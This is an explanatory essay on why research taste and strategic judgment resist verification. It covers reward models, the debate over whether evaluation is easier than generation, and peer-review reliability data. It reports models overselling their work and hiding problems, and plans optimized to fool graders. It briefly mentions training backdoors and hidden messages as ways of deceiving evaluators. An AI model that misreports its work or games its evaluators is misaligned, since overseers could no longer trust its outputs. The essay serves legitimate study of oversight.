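# The argument that research taste and strategic judgment need human-like evaluators

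## What does the argument claim?

AI developers improve language models partly by scoring the models' work and adjusting the models towards whatever scored well. For some kinds of work, a program can do the scoring by running code against tests or checking a mathematical proof line by line. No such program exists for deciding whether a research idea matters or whether a company's plan will work once competitors respond. Some AI researchers think this is because telling good ideas from bad ones may take roughly the same ability as having good ideas. If so, training for such work has to rely on the judgments of people or other models, even though those judgments have faults.

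Research taste is the ability to pick problems worth solving, choose informative experiments and interpret the results. Strategic judgment is the ability to tell whether a plan will achieve its goal when conditions are uncertain and other people respond to it.

### A choice between two proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded many small examples of the difficulty. They had Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, write proposals for research on AI safety. Experienced researchers then scored the proposals three at a time, first alone and then after talking with a partner. One set of three was about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Proposal A was to check directly whether jailbreak methods leave distinctive traces. One researcher ranked it first because it was the simplest and most basic step, and she knew of no papers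 on it. Her partner thought A lacked novelty and preferred proposal C, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Both ranked proposal B last. They still disagreed after the discussion. She gave A and C the same score, 3 out of 5, but still put A nominally ahead, and he kept C slightly higher.

In this case Claude is the producer, the one who makes the work, and the two researchers are evaluators. Their verdicts could be used to select a project or to train the model that proposed it.

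If Claude had written software instead, anyone could compile it, run it and apply unit tests, which are small programs that feed the code a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs, accepting one only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists both software and proofs among the tasks where checking is easier than solving, though it notes that tests only partly cover larger software systems. A verifier is a procedure like these that checks work against a fixed criterion without relying on anyone's opinion. Even in mathematics, verifiers can answer only a narrow range of questions. Lean can certify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving, which is a question much like the comparison between A and C.

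### How a score becomes training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. A verifiable reward comes from a verifier, which might give 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it fails any. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each attempt with others at the same task. If four of sixteen attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. The algorithm rescales these differences and uses them to update the model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) credit verifiable rewards with large gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, because the scores are easy to obtain and high in quality.

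Where no verifier exists, developers can build a stand-in. A reward model is a model that they train to predict an evaluator's verdicts. In the classic recipe people compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a score *r* to every output so that the scores reproduce the choices:

P(A preferred to C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(C)))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that an evaluator prefers A, and a one-point lead for A raises that to about 73 percent. If one researcher picks A and the other picks C, and there is no other data, the best fit gives both proposals the same score, so training favors neither. The formula has no term for which project would have turned out better. Some newer reward models are language models that read the work, write a critique and end with a grade. Ye and Benton built theirs this way, either giving the grader a rubric or worked examples, or training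 it on an expert's written critiques.

In preference-based training, researchers collect verdicts, fit a reward model to them, and then run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. When the verdicts come from people, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but another model can also supply them. In one of Ye and Benton's experiments, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, learned to write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given research proposal. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert, and a grader built from Haiku scored the plans during training. In one version, the researchers periodically had the stand-in expert grade the plans. When those grades began to fall, they paused training, collected new critiques, updated the grader, and resumed.

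### The four steps

The argument joins these mechanics to a claim about judging.

1. Judging novelty, importance and strategic soundness takes about as much ability as producing the work.
2. So no cheap verifier exists for these qualities.
3. So training for them must use the preferences of people or models.
4. So the trained model inherits the ways in which those preferences fail.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, addresses why the missing verifier matters so much. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He bases verifiability on five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks true quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. The choice between A and C lacks at least the first two.

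Step 1 has two readings with different consequences. Under the stronger one, the evaluator must be about as capable as the producer. Ranking proposals A and C requires knowing what others have published and having a sense of which effects are likely to show up and what result would change anyone's mind. Someone with all that could probably have written the proposals, and extra time or pay does little to help an evaluator without it. If models overtake people at research, people would lose the ability to grade them.

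On the weaker reading, the argument claims only that evaluation is slow, expensive and noisy. Competent evaluators exist, but there are too few of them and they work too slowly for training. Ye and Benton note that much earlier work on supervising AI deals with outputs that are too difficult for any human to judge, while they study outputs that people could judge if the models did not produce them so fast. Training directly on the expert's scores took them up to the order of 100,000 graded outputs. Each researcher in the TASTE study had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal. At that pace, scoring 100,000 outputs would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

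If evaluation is only expensive and noisy, a large enough budget shrinks the problem. When Ye and Benton had a model grade the same short story repeatedly, the grades varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging sixteen independent grades would cut that to about one point, but it would not remove an error that all sixteen share, such as a bias toward fashionable topics. If the evaluator lacks the ability to judge the work, "no cheap verifier" understates the problem, because there would be no expensive verifier either.

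### The premise between steps 2 and 3

Without verifiers, choices can still be judged by realized outcomes (what happened after a choice was made) as well as by preferences. Somebody could fund both A and C and see what each project finds. A strategy memo that nobody can grade today makes predictions that will come true or fail within months. Step 3 therefore needs a further premise, that realized outcomes cannot adequately replace preferences.

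One ground for that premise is the money and time needed to test an idea. Baig and colleagues modeled their proposals on human-written ones that allowed four months, one or two researchers and $15,000 of computing a month. Comparing two such projects could therefore use up to $120,000 of computing before anyone learned the result. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which someone can propose in a moment but which takes years to test on a population.

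Some outcomes are also too dangerous to test. Jan Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI on hard tasks, counts running code or performing an experiment as outcome-based evaluation and says that many questions have no good version of it. He does not want to let an AI agent act in order to find out whether its actions would harm someone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make a similar point about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. They say that in most fields repeated work does correct such mistakes, so their defense of the premise covers AI safety but does not settle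 whether it holds in ordinary science and business.

The word "must" in step 3 also excludes a less direct route, in which a model trains on checkable tasks and acquires research taste as a by-product. Bowkis and colleagues consider this route possible but see a large unsolved problem with it, because nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way to evaluate it.

### Who holds which part

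Researchers tend to defend one or two steps of the argument, and few defend all of it. Much of their vocabulary comes from Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in a 2024 essay. Bowkis and colleagues then defined the two terms. In their definitions, a crisp task has clear criteria, success can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are examples. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Most tasks fall somewhere in between.

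*Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), an essay on testing AI systems, traces fuzziness to two causes, unclear goals and difficulty checking whether a goal has been reached. The comparison of A with C involves both. The two researchers gave novelty different weight, and even if they had agreed on the weights, neither could have known what the projects would find.

Bowkis and colleagues define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as fuzzy tasks on which human judgment "is systematically flawed". Identifying a picture of a bus is fuzzy but not hard to supervise, because people recognize one easily even though they find it difficult to specify what makes it a picture of a bus. One of their examples of a hard-to-supervise task is steering a body of research, which requires research taste to decide whether a direction is worth pursuing. Their historical case is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century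 physicists widely believed light to travel through, despite the lack of evidence for it. They argue that human approval does not show correctness on such tasks, so training on it will leave errors of the kind reviewers miss. This defends step 4 without depending on the comparison of abilities in step 1, since evaluators could find judging easier than producing and still make the same mistakes every time.

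Leike's position is mixed. He has argued since 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation, and in the 2024 talk he applied this to alignment research, so he disagrees with the stronger reading of step 1. In January 2026 he was still optimistic, but in *Alignment is not solved* he reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had spent a good part of 2025 on them. He did not know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks his team had labels for do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning. He also acknowledged that automated research might hit a bottleneck at "fuzzy tasks like applying research taste that we don't know how to evaluate reliably".

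He did not expect the bottleneck to be fatal. Developers could collect examples of good taste and train models on them directly. They could also let models try many ideas, including ones a researcher with better taste would skip, and filter the findings afterwards. Or they could have models replicate the most interesting results many times. He also wrote that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on research, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if people still made those decisions. In an April 2026 post on X, Leike wrote more bluntly that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate.

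Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, comes closest to stating step 1, though he hedges it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) he describes a class of very hard-to-check tasks. Human experts often disagree about them, programmatic checks don't help, the work may be conceptually confusing, and verification "might not be that much easier than generation". He is concerned that models, in his experience, oversell their work and play down its problems. He gave about a 70 percent chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on the sort of work he gives them, but thought similar behavior very likely to persist on the very hard-to-check tasks. He mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check work in training, so the behavior would be a result of what step 4 describes.

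A version of step 3 also appears in model evaluation. Baig and colleagues write that researchers have to use human judgment as ground truth when evaluating models on the tasks that are hardest to verify, although people often disagree about what the truth is.

On another view, step 3 is true but not a great obstacle. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, and the algorithm runs the same way whether the number comes from a unit test or a reward model. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could therefore use preferences as the reward and reinforce whatever reasoning leads to answers that people like. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model, released in January 2025. In a late stage of training, fixed rules supplied the rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models supplied them for general requests.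 Ye and Benton's experiment applies the same idea to research planning, and training Haiku directly on the expert's scores raised its grades by 18 points. Critics of the approach accept that grades rise, but they object that the training rewards plans for looking good to the grader, and that under enough pressure the plans that look good are no longer the ones that are good.

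## Is judging a piece of work easier than producing it?

Step 1 of the argument contradicts a common rule of thumb among AI researchers, that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike defended the rule in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He hoped that AI systems would do most alignment research while people evaluated it. That saves labor only if evaluating the research takes much less effort than doing it.

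### Leike's examples

His first example is a class of mathematical problems. Solving a Sudoku puzzle can take many attempts, but checking a filled grid only requires looking for repeated digits, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The filled grid is the certificate for the question "does this puzzle have a solution?" NP includes a class called P, the questions that a computer can also answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

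Leike's other examples are less formal. People who could never play professional soccer can read the scoreboard, and chess fans can count the pieces each side has left. Shoppers compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if the assessments carried no information, promotions and firings would be close to random. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Review committees still agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

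Some of these cases are more like judging a research idea than others. A soccer score comes from a verifier, the rules for counting goals. A mid-game chess position is closer to a business plan because its value depends on moves not yet made, and Leike concedes that it can be hard to judge well. Shoppers can hold a phone and see how long its battery lasts, but they would need laboratory equipment to test nutritional supplements, and Leike notes that poor products often flood that market. The NeurIPS figure shows that committees are fairly consistent, but the reviewers themselves decide which papers get in, so Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

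He also lists tasks that are harder to judge than to do. Signing your name is easier than checking whether a signature is genuine. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell that the encrypted file contains one. Deliberate deception may also make evaluation much harder. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, and an evaluator who had never heard of this technique would approve the training code.

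Leike leaves open how much of the evaluator's advantage remains when the evaluator can't run the code. If a program might contain an attack, nobody can safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Someone evaluating a proposal for a four-month research project is in a similar position, because until the project is carried out, they have to predict its results from the text.

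### The halting problem

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the inference from NP. NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so comparing it with P shows only that checking is easier than solving for problems that are easy to check.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly determine whether every program halts. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program D that reads another program's code and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own code as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping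 if the answer is no. Given its own code, D halts exactly when the checker's answer is no. The checker is wrong about D, so it can't exist.

Some of Wentworth's readers pointed out that the example gives the producer and the checker different questions. The producer can pick any program that halts, while the checker must judge whatever program they are given. When both face the same yes-or-no question, checking cannot be harder than answering, because a checker who knows the producer's method can repeat it and compare the answers. For example, someone who can decide which of two experiments to run can check a colleague's decision by making the same decision themselves. This guarantee does not extend to open-ended work, because someone can write an excellent proposal and still not know whether a colleague's very different proposal is good.

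### Checking one piece of work

Several replies to Wentworth's post argued that nobody needs a checker that works on every program, because an evaluator only has to judge the one presented. One reader compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can accept one with no loops or calls to itself, since it must run out of instructions. The customer can send back a program that is hard to judge, such as one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one.

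An evaluator who sends work back shifts the burden of proof to the producer, who often has evidence that the evaluator lacks. For example, an evaluator given only the number 10,403 has to search for its factors to find out whether it is the product of two primes, and the search becomes extremely slow when the primes are hundreds of digits long. If the producer also supplies the primes, 101 and 103, the evaluator only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime.

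Programmers write useful software even though Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to almost any question about what a program does. *Design, implement and verify* attributes this to a similar approach, in which programmers develop a program together with an understanding of why it does what they want.

For a research proposal, the producer's evidence would be the earlier papers, pilot results and reasoning behind it. An evaluator who funds only proposals whose reasoning they can follow will make fewer bad choices, but will also reject good ideas that are hard to explain. Being this selective does no harm to a customer who wants a program that halts, because there are plenty of programs that can easily be shown to halt. But a research field may lose a good deal, since the ideas it most needs could be ones its evaluators cannot yet follow.

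The policy also fails against a producer who wants to deceive, who will avoid work that looks doubtful and search for work that is wrong but looks fine. One participant argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Someone replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The chance required depends on how much harm a missed mistake would do.

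A second model can help people judge a piece of work by pointing out its flaws. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a language model that writes an entire code base. People are not very good at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points one out, they can confirm it more easily than they could have found it. Confirming one bug does not show that no others remain, however. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post observed that a user can fix every problem an AI system reports and still have no reason to trust it when it reports none.

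### Mathematics or complicated judgment?

Wentworth had argued about this earlier in 2022 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. They were commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, in which Leike proposed building a system just good enough at alignment research to help people find better methods. Wentworth objected that choosing research because it looks promising to a reviewer also favors research that fools the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

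Christiano replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognize good work far more easily than they produce it, even without formal statements of theorems. In other fields, the work relies on "complicated judgments" and the search for clever arguments contributes little. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle, with some parts much easier to evaluate than others.

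Wentworth agreed that fields differ and attributed this to how robustly their main concepts are formulated. Mathematics, physics and computer science have very robust formulations, he argued, while alignment research does not have them yet. Even in physics, evaluation becomes hard where no such formulation exists. Christiano was not persuaded, and replied that people can recognize a robust formulation much more easily than they can invent one. Neither offered measurements, but if Christiano is right, the members of a young field can tell good work from bad before its concepts are settled, which is much of what people mean by research taste.

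Wentworth also offered a counting argument. He considered all the possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would accept as good alignment proposals. Far fewer would also be good, he argued, because each extra condition of any complexity shrinks the set exponentially. Another participant gave illustrative numbers: 2^200 proposals that look promising, of which 2^100 are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10^30 chance of being correct, and selecting further for a promising appearance would not help.

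Christiano pointed out that the same calculation would rule out nearly everything human researchers write, a conclusion he thought only partly true. The calculation ignores how documents are produced, since nobody picks them at random. Wentworth answered that people can inspect the process behind their own proposals, while an AI system might think so differently that it would find it easier to fake a readable argument than to follow one. If so, the risk depends on how the producer works as well as on the evaluator's skill.

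In the discussion, Leike separated a strong version of his claim from a weak one. The strong version is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was unlikely, though he did not rule it out for the first systems that can do useful alignment research. The weak version is that, given the same AI help, people are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he was generally optimistic about that. He said training on human verdicts alone would be enough only if the strong version held.

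*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* repeats the argument that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find a solution alone. One participant in the earlier discussion expected the opposite problem, that people would too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of cryptography. Christiano answered that recognizing a good encryption system is clearly easier than creating one. The participant replied that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning how to recognize a good encryption system.

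The AES estimate is only a guess, but it points to training time that Leike's comparison of 1,000 hours with 12 leaves out. The reviewers could finish in 12 hours because they had spent years learning what to look for, so the difference in hours is weak evidence that judging the work takes less ability than producing it.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) with examples from his own house. He wrote that if he researched almost any object there, he would usually find flaws he had not known to look for and would gladly have paid to have fixed. Because buyers overlook such flaws, manufacturers have no reason to remove them. This is good evidence that judging is often hard, but it is not enough to establish step 1, because a buyer who overlooks a flaw in a refrigerator may still find judging refrigerators much easier than building one.

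Readers of that post also argued over whether choosing a refrigerator falls outside NP. To be in NP, the choice would need evidence, which anyone could check quickly, that this model best serves the buyer's long-term values, and nobody knows how to write down such a test. One reader replied that the choice is not a problem in the computer scientist's sense, because the reader could not describe any computation that would succeed, however slow. Counting all the solutions of a logical formula probably lies outside NP too, but it can be done slowly by trying every case.

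In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. He is most optimistic about automating the kinds that experiments and formal methods can test. He hopes that a great deal of this work would help people safely automate the rest, which he calls conceptual research.

### What a proof of each quality would need

Complexity classes apply to research ideas and business plans only by analogy, but the analogy is useful for asking how much evidence would confirm a claim and how much would refute it. The answers differ for claims about novelty, importance and strategic soundness.

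An idea is new only if no earlier work contains it. A single earlier paper can disprove that, but confirming it means searching everything, including work that uses other terms or was never published. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one participant described a claim of the same form, that a plan contains no hidden message, as closer to co-NP than to NP. In co-NP problems, "no" answers have short certificates, whereas in NP problems "yes" answers do. In the TASTE example, the researcher who favored proposal A knew of no papers on it. Her partner could have shown with one citation that it wasn't new, but she couldn't have proved it was new by listing the papers she had read.

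A dispute from 2026 shows how a search for earlier work can miss unpublished results. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026).

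A search of published papers would have missed the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. Only people who already knew of that work could challenge the novelty of Anthropic's result, and even then somebody had to judge whether the two findings were the same. A program can therefore mark a proposal down when it finds a close match in the literature, but finding none is only weak evidence that the proposal is new.

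The importance of a piece of work depends on how the future with it differs from the future without it. If a laboratory publishes a method that another group would have published six months later, its contribution is six months of earlier use, however widely people adopt the method. Nobody has evidence about either future when choosing the project, and afterwards people observe only one of them. A literature search cannot refute a claim of importance, either. But the producer also has to forecast and has no privileged view of the future, so the difficulty of judging importance does not by itself mean that the evaluator needs the producer's abilities.

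A strategically sound plan has to survive what other people do in response. If *r* stands for a rival's reply and *c* for the planner's answer to it, the claim is:

for every *r*₁ there is a *c*₁ such that for every *r*₂ there is a *c*₂ … such that the plan succeeds

Suppose the rival has five options in each of ten rounds. A proof that lists the planner's answer to every possible sequence of replies would contain 5 + 25 + … + 5^10 answers, or about 12.2 million. Refuting the plan can take just as long, because a critic who names a threatening reply still has to show that the planner has no good answer to it.

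Many questions of this kind, such as who can force a win in a game of limited length, belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest of these problems have no short certificate for either "yes" or "no". The participant who brought up hidden messages thought that recognizing the first half of a plan to take over the world might be closer to PSPACE.

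Some plans have short proofs. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. If the game starts with two equal piles, the second player can win by copying each of the first player's moves in the other pile, and that rule covers every possible game. A plan can also have a short refutation. For example, a plan that needs a supplier to deliver twice what its factory can make will fail whatever rivals do. Most business plans probably fall between these cases, and an evaluator can only work through the replies that seem most likely. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, is one proposal for checking the long arguments that such plans need.

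The planner faces the same 12.2 million cases as the evaluator. A planner who has not worked through them all, or found a rule that covers them, does not know that the plan is sound either. The length of the proof therefore makes soundness hard for both to establish, and it does not show which of them needs more ability.

### Recognizing a new construction

In October 2026 the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz judged a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for years without managing to prove. OpenAI had released the AI-written proof that month. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002, and the proof implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Moshkovitz thinks the proof introduces a completely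 new construction.

OpenAI also released a version for the proof assistant Lean, but Lean cannot check whether the construction is new, so someone who knew the field had to judge that. Moshkovitz recognized the construction as new although she had not found it herself, which counts against the stronger reading of step 1.

She had unusual advantages, however. Few people know the problem as well as she does, so the case does not show that a much weaker evaluator could have done the same. She was also judging a finished proof that a computer could check, while someone reading a proposal has to guess whether the idea will work. And complexity theorists had already established over two decades that a proof would matter, by working out what would follow if the conjecture were true. An evaluator choosing among unexplored research problems would also have to judge which ones matter, and the Unique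 Games proof does not test that ability.

### What theory can settle about step 1

Wentworth's halting program shows that judging is not always easier than producing. If P and NP differ, some problems in NP have solutions that are easier to check than to find. But theory cannot determine how able an evaluator of research has to be, because its results concern the number of steps a computation takes as formal problems grow larger, while step 1 compares the abilities of particular people and models on work that nobody has stated formally.

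Theory gives firmer support to step 2, the claim that no easy method of verification exists. Confirming novelty takes an exhaustive search, confirming importance takes knowing how a future that never happens would have gone, and confirming soundness may take a proof too long for anyone to write. These obstacles remain even if judging takes much less ability than producing. A defender of the argument could therefore give up the stronger reading of step 1 and keep step 2, but would lose the prediction that people can no longer grade research once models surpass them at it. Testing that prediction requires measuring how well evaluators judge work they could not have produced, and Moshkovitz's verdict is only one case.

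## How well do human experts judge novelty and importance?

Most measurements of how well people judge research come from peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers and grant proposals. Some studies measure how often two evaluators agree. Others try to measure how often their verdicts are right, usually by comparing them with later events such as citations. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes two hypothetical committees that would agree with each other but choose badly, because both select papers by counting their references.

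Disagreement between committees limits how accurate they can be. If every paper has one right verdict, one committee must be wrong whenever two disagree. Two committees that disagree on 23 percent of papers must therefore have an average error rate of at least 11.5 percent. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since both committees can make the same mistake.

### The NeurIPS experiments

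In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the program of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference in Leike's example. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. Both committees finished reviewing 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of this experiment from 2021. Pairs of committees judged 882 papers without knowing about each other and disagreed on 203, or 23.0 percent, which matches Leike's figure of 77 percent agreement.

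Agreement of 77 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because NeurIPS turns down most papers. A committee that rejected everything would have agreed with a real 2021 committee about 77 percent of the time. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

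The 2021 committees accepted 22.7 percent of the papers in the experiment. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 64.9 percent of the papers, so their observed agreement of 77 percent gives a kappa of about 0.34. At an acceptance rate of 25 percent, they would by chance both accept 6.25 percent of the papers (0.25²) and both reject 56.25 percent (0.75²), agreeing on 62.5 percent. The same observed agreement would then give a kappa of 0.145 / 0.375, or about 0.39.

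Authors also withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the initial reviews. Each withdrawal removed both copies, so it counts as an agreement even though neither committee made the decision. Excluding those papers lowers kappa a little further.

| Experiment | Papers | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 74.1% | 61.3% | 0.33 |
| 2021, all papers | 882 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.34 |
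| 2021, without withdrawn papers | 764 | 73.4% | 61.3% | 0.31 |

Authors tended to withdraw papers with poor reviews, which both committees might well have rejected, so the fairest figure for 2021 is probably between 0.31 and 0.34. The committees did clearly better than chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Many of the disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written and asked for their reaction. In 48 percent of responses, they called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In another 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. More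 careful checking could have prevented those errors.

The committees did worst at picking out the best work. NeurIPS highlights a few accepted papers with talks, partly because they may interest a broad audience. One set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choice would have put about one paper on both, so the committees got only about 8 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Choosing which research most deserves attention is closer to research taste than deciding whether a paper is good enough to publish.

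Similar disagreement seems to occur in other years and at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to simulate pairs of ICLR committees from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no robust trend over time. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. It gave 21.9 percent instead of 26.6 percent once withdrawn papers were left out.

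### How much of a score depends on the work

Cortes and Lawrence wanted to know why the 2014 committees disagreed. They modeled each review score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for the paper quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for reviewer leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. After correcting for leniency, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Some of that may reflect different priorities, because NeurIPS asked for a single score covering technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, and left reviewers to decide how much each counted. The two researchers who disagreed over proposals A and C in the TASTE study had the same difficulty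 with novelty.

The 2014 reviewers also judged importance by answering yes or no to whether the paper could have a major impact on part of the field. The two committees' average answers had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall quality scores. The yes-or-no format would lower the correlation somewhat, but grant reviewers show similarly weak agreement.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, studied proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. They had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, so that each proposal got about 26 reviews. From these they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between proposals as reviewers see them. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average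 of *n* reviewers has reliability:

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The NIH usually assigns about three reviewers to a proposal. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2. That implies an *r* of about 0.08 for a single reviewer. For twelve reviewers the formula then gives 0.5, which matches their estimate. Reaching 0.5 for the significance of a project would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they can count publications and past grants. Forscher and colleagues warn that such counting would make reviewers agree whether or not it identifies good projects.

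Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement. They had 43 reviewers judge 25 NIH applications in a simulation of the agency's procedure, and the reviewers showed no agreement about which applications were better. According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer consistently turned the weaknesses they listed into a score, but the way they did this varied between reviewers.

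Discussion made reviewers agree more with others on their own panel, but it did not produce agreement between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After the panels met, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. An AI developer who treats one panel's consensus as the correct answer could therefore be training a model on that panel's habits.

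However, all of Pier's applications had eventually won funding, as had all 48 in the study by Forscher and colleagues, though half of those 48 failed in their original form. Reliability depends on how much the proposals differ, so even competent reviewers will show little agreement if all the candidates are good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical proposals that ranged from poor to excellent. Over the whole set, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 to 0.43, which would put three reviewers at about 0.65. When they kept only the best proposals, their estimates fell sharply, sometimes to exactly zero.

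Grant reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones fairly consistently, but they have much more trouble ranking the strong ones. A funder who can support one application in ten has to rank strong proposals, and so does a research leader choosing the next project.

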